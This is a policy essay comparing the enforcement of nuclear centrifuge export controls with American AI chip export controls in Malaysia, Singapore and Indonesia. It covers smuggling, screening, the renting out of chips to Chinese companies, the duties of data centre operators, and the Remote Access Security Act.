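Malaysian nuclear experts could not tell from photographs what SCOPE's parts were for. An AI server is much easier to identify because it has a maker's label and a serial number. Malaysia's directive also gives officers nine product codes to look for. If smugglers have changed the labels, an engineer can switch the machine on and read the chip's model from its software. A hub's customs service can therefore identify AI servers without a foreign specialist, which favours distributed enforcement.

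Finding an AI server in transit is weaker evidence of diversion than finding a centrifuge would be. Few countries enrich uranium, so an officer who recognised a crate of complete centrifuges in Dubai would have had good reason to hold it, regardless of its paperwork. AI servers in Port Klang are ordinary cargo. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), and a diverter could plausibly name any of them as the end user.

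Suppose 1,000 companies in a hub order AI servers and 50 plan to send them on to China. A screening test that catches 80 per cent of the diverters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest companies will flag 40 diverters and 95 honest companies. About seven in ten of the flagged companies are honest, so somebody has to visit them or check their tax and electricity records. Local officials can do that more cheaply than an American officer who covers three countries from Singapore.

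A licence requirement for a whole country also burdens its many honest buyers. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said her government would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, as Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

Ordinary centrifuge materials posed the same problem. SCOPE's aluminium attracted no attention because many legitimate businesses buy it. AI servers are as recognisable as a complete centrifuge, but they have nearly as many legitimate uses as aluminium.

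### Old centrifuges and old chips

Centrifuge designs from the 1970s still had buyers two decades later, and equipment meant for Libya could be held in Dubai for another customer. A year's delay to a shipment therefore did the buyer limited harm, and a prosecutor who took several years might still recover something useful.

Chips lose value faster than centrifuge parts because better ones keep arriving. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every two years, a server that customs officers hold for a year and then return will have lost about 30 per cent of its value relative to new machines. A hold is therefore a partial success even if no conviction follows. Late punishment achieves less for the same reason. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List about two years after opening its investigation, and in that time a diverted chip could do much of its most valuable work.

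This favours agencies that can act early, either BIS before the chips ship or the hub's customs service while they are in port. It is also a reason not to rely on the supplier regimes, where one member can delay a change to the control list for years.

Old chips have held their value better in China than this calculation implies. Servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, had tripled in price there by June 2026, so scarcity can keep an outdated chip worth smuggling.

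### One bomb's worth

Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year, so about 1,000 would have been enough for one a year. A country's first bomb immediately changes its position towards its neighbours, and a second adds much less.

Computing power has no such obvious threshold, because a developer with fewer chips can run the same calculation for longer. The table applies the same seizure rates to both goods. The chip figures are based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's figures for China's other chips. The baseline is a calculation that would take 100 days on all the chips in China if officials had stopped none of the smuggling.

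| Share of the goods stopped | Libya's potential output, in bombs' worth of uranium a year | Time for the calculation in China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 days |
| Half | 5 | About 120 days |
| 90 per cent | 1 | About 142 days |
| All | 0 | About 148 days |

If officials had stopped 90 per cent of the centrifuges, Libya would still have had enough for a bomb every year. Stopping half the chip trade would have achieved about two-fifths of the delay possible from stopping all of it. One lax hub can defeat the purpose of nuclear controls, which is a strong reason to require every state to enforce them. Chip controls can be worthwhile even if American licensing misses some shipments or only two or three hubs enforce the rules strictly.

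The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks in the table. A centrifuge needs all its parts, and SCOPE made no rotors, so officials could have crippled Libya's plant by stopping one essential component, whereas a diverted server is useful on its own.

A few developers may also end up with a large share of the smuggled chips. If officials had stopped 90 per cent of the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, 66,000 H100-equivalents would still have got through. If one developer had bought them all and run them at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days, they would have performed about 2 × 10^26 operations. That is more than twenty times the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Partial enforcement may therefore do little to slow the best-connected developer in a country, even though it slows the country's developers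 on average.

A further objection is that some dangerous uses need very few chips. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Somebody who wanted a downloaded model of that size to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen might need only one such server. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes would fill seven eight-chip servers.

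For these uses the first few chips matter most, as the first thousand centrifuges did. But that is a weak reason to search more containers, because no customs service could keep every server out of a country as large as China, and the US government now licenses some H200 sales there. Limits on who can obtain a dangerous model would help more. Chip controls can limit how many copies of a model a country can run and how large a model it can train, and those limits are a sensible aim for enforcement.

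### Whose interest the controls serve

Libya and Iran had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as nearly every state has, and had promised not to build nuclear weapons. A hub that stopped centrifuge parts was therefore helping to enforce a promise the buyer had made. Even the Malaysian police report, which defended SCOPE at length and argued that its managers had not known where the parts were going, did not claim that Libya was entitled to them.

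China has not promised to do without AI chips. Some of America's reasons for denying it the chips could appeal to other governments. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the same rule because the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and because it would help protect America's lead in AI. A Malaysian minister may well share the worry about cyberattacks but has no obvious reason to care whether America stays ahead.

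The US government has also weighed its controls against good relations with China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The government of a hub that trades heavily with China can weigh enforcement against that relationship in the same way.

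Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he would accept American conditions on American companies in Malaysia, but none that stopped Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he described one condition as allowing chips made in Malaysia by American companies to be exported only to the United States. The November rule contains no such condition, so he may have meant a separate demand in trade talks. He accepted because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Malaysia will probably cooperate on those terms only as long as it needs American investment more than Chinese.

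Malaysia also has far more money at stake in AI chips than it had in centrifuge parts. SCOPE's order was worth $3.4 million, and refusing it would have cost the country almost nothing. Data centres have brought in nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA, and *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the American restrictions could affect tens of thousands of jobs. Malaysia therefore has reason both to help Washington, which controls the supply of chips, and to avoid turning away Chinese customers.

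The UAE agreed to the goal of nuclear nonproliferation when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, but it had no export control law until 2007. Malaysia wrote a permit rule for AI chips without any treaty requiring it. The legitimacy of the controls therefore does not seem to predict well whether a hub will pass a law. It may matter more for work that Washington cannot see, such as a customs officer passing on a tip without being asked or a prosecutor taking on a difficult case. If hubs do that work grudgingly, the United States has to do more itself, but it still needs their consent to inspect a warehouse.

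Hubs have been most willing to act against deception. Singapore charged its traders with fraud, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would not let itself "be used to get around export controls", as Tang reports. But a Chinese company can also openly rent access to American chips in Malaysia.

### Suitcases in Kuala Lumpur, racks in Jakarta

The customer, often acting through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia, signs a contract with a company that owns servers in a data centre. Its engineers log in from China, upload their data, train the model on the chips in Malaysia and download the result. If ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's central estimates are right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than smugglers have brought into China.

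Some customers carry the data by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data, trained a model there and planned to take the results home. Their employer had previously rented through a Singapore subsidiary, the newspaper reported, but had since registered a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent.

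In November 2025 the same newspaper described a larger arrangement in Indonesia. Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat installed the racks in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health care. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with American export controls.

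Both arrangements appear to have been lawful. BIS did not then require a licence to export the chips to Indonesia or Malaysia, and Inspur's place on the Entity List did not automatically extend to a partly owned company in California. Under BIS's long-standing advice, the rental itself was not an export either. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

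Since 19 November 2026, chips rented to a company headquartered in China have needed a licence if together they exceed the equivalent of about 760 H100s. INF Tech's chips equal about 5,800 H100s, more than seven times the limit. The 300 servers in Malaysia would hold about three times the limit if each had eight H100s. If those rentals are still running, the operators have until mid-February to get licences. BIS may grant them, because it reviews these applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

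A customer can stay below the limit and still use a lot of computing power. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year. That is about the amount of training computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, though the largest developers now use far more. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds data centres together only if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would suit a company running finished models, since each site can serve different users. To train one large model, it would have to link the sites, and BIS would then count them together.

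### What the landlord knows

Customs officers can do almost nothing about this. The servers arrive lawfully and stay where they are, so software that verified their location would find nothing wrong. The valuable export is the model, which is a file. A 500-gigabyte model would take less than seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Customs could have inspected the four engineers' hard drives, but hard drives are ordinary luggage, and the November rule removed the separate American control on AI model weights.

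The data centre operator knows much more. It has the contract and payment records, and it can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. The operator can also cut the customer off in minutes, whereas nobody can remotely switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen unless its maker built in a way to do so. Renting is therefore easier to police than smuggling if the operator has a duty to monitor its customers and a reason to comply. But ending a contract does not recover a model the customer has already copied, just as seizing centrifuges could not recover Khan's electronic drawings.

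The most useful duty for operators is to find out who the customer really is. BIS now requires them to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. An operator that had checked only the registration of the engineers' employer would have found a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors. Asking who owned the offshore parent, where the money came from and where the users logged in would have revealed more, though customers can disguise their location. Operators could also keep records of large jobs and report them to a regulator. An operator can tell when a customer has passed a limit based on volume without reading the customer's data.

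Operators have a strong incentive not to ask. At a hypothetical $5 per chip per hour, renting out 2,304 chips all year would bring in about $100 million, roughly what Indosat paid for its racks. But BIS can threaten operators that ignore the rule with "future export restrictions". A shell company could ignore that threat, but a data centre operator will need to replace its ageing chips with new ones from Nvidia in a few years. Centralized enforcement is therefore better suited to remote access than to smuggling, because the businesses involved are large, easy to find and dependent on American technology.

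Malaysia's government could add to that pressure, because its officials can inspect an operator's records without asking Washington, and it already approves data centre projects. It could make customer checks a condition of approval, which would also bind operators that bought their chips from someone other than Nvidia. So far it has promised only to notify the 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicates its requirements, according to Malaysiakini. That passes on an American rule instead of creating a Malaysian one, and it fits Anwar's refusal to accept limits on Chinese investors. Stopping a rental demands more of a hub than stopping a fraud, because it means turning away a customer who has usually broken no Malaysian law.

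### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule still regulates remote access by controlling the chips. When a data centre takes on a Chinese customer years after buying its servers, BIS treats the change of use as needing a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The operator could argue that it has not exported or transferred anything. The Remote Access Security Act, which the New York Republican Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would address that argument by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can control. BIS could then require a licence for the rental, wherever the chips are and however long they have been there.

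Tang reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House. The Senate has not passed it, and unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Lawler may have to reintroduce it. The November rule does not depend on the bill, but a later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The bill would make BIS's authority more secure but would not require BIS to use it.

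Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced a gentler proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026 to let US cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give American companies the legal clarity to report bad actors. That could help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears being sued. It would do little about a provider that would rather not know about misuse, and it offers no obvious way to reach a foreign operator in Johor or Jakarta.
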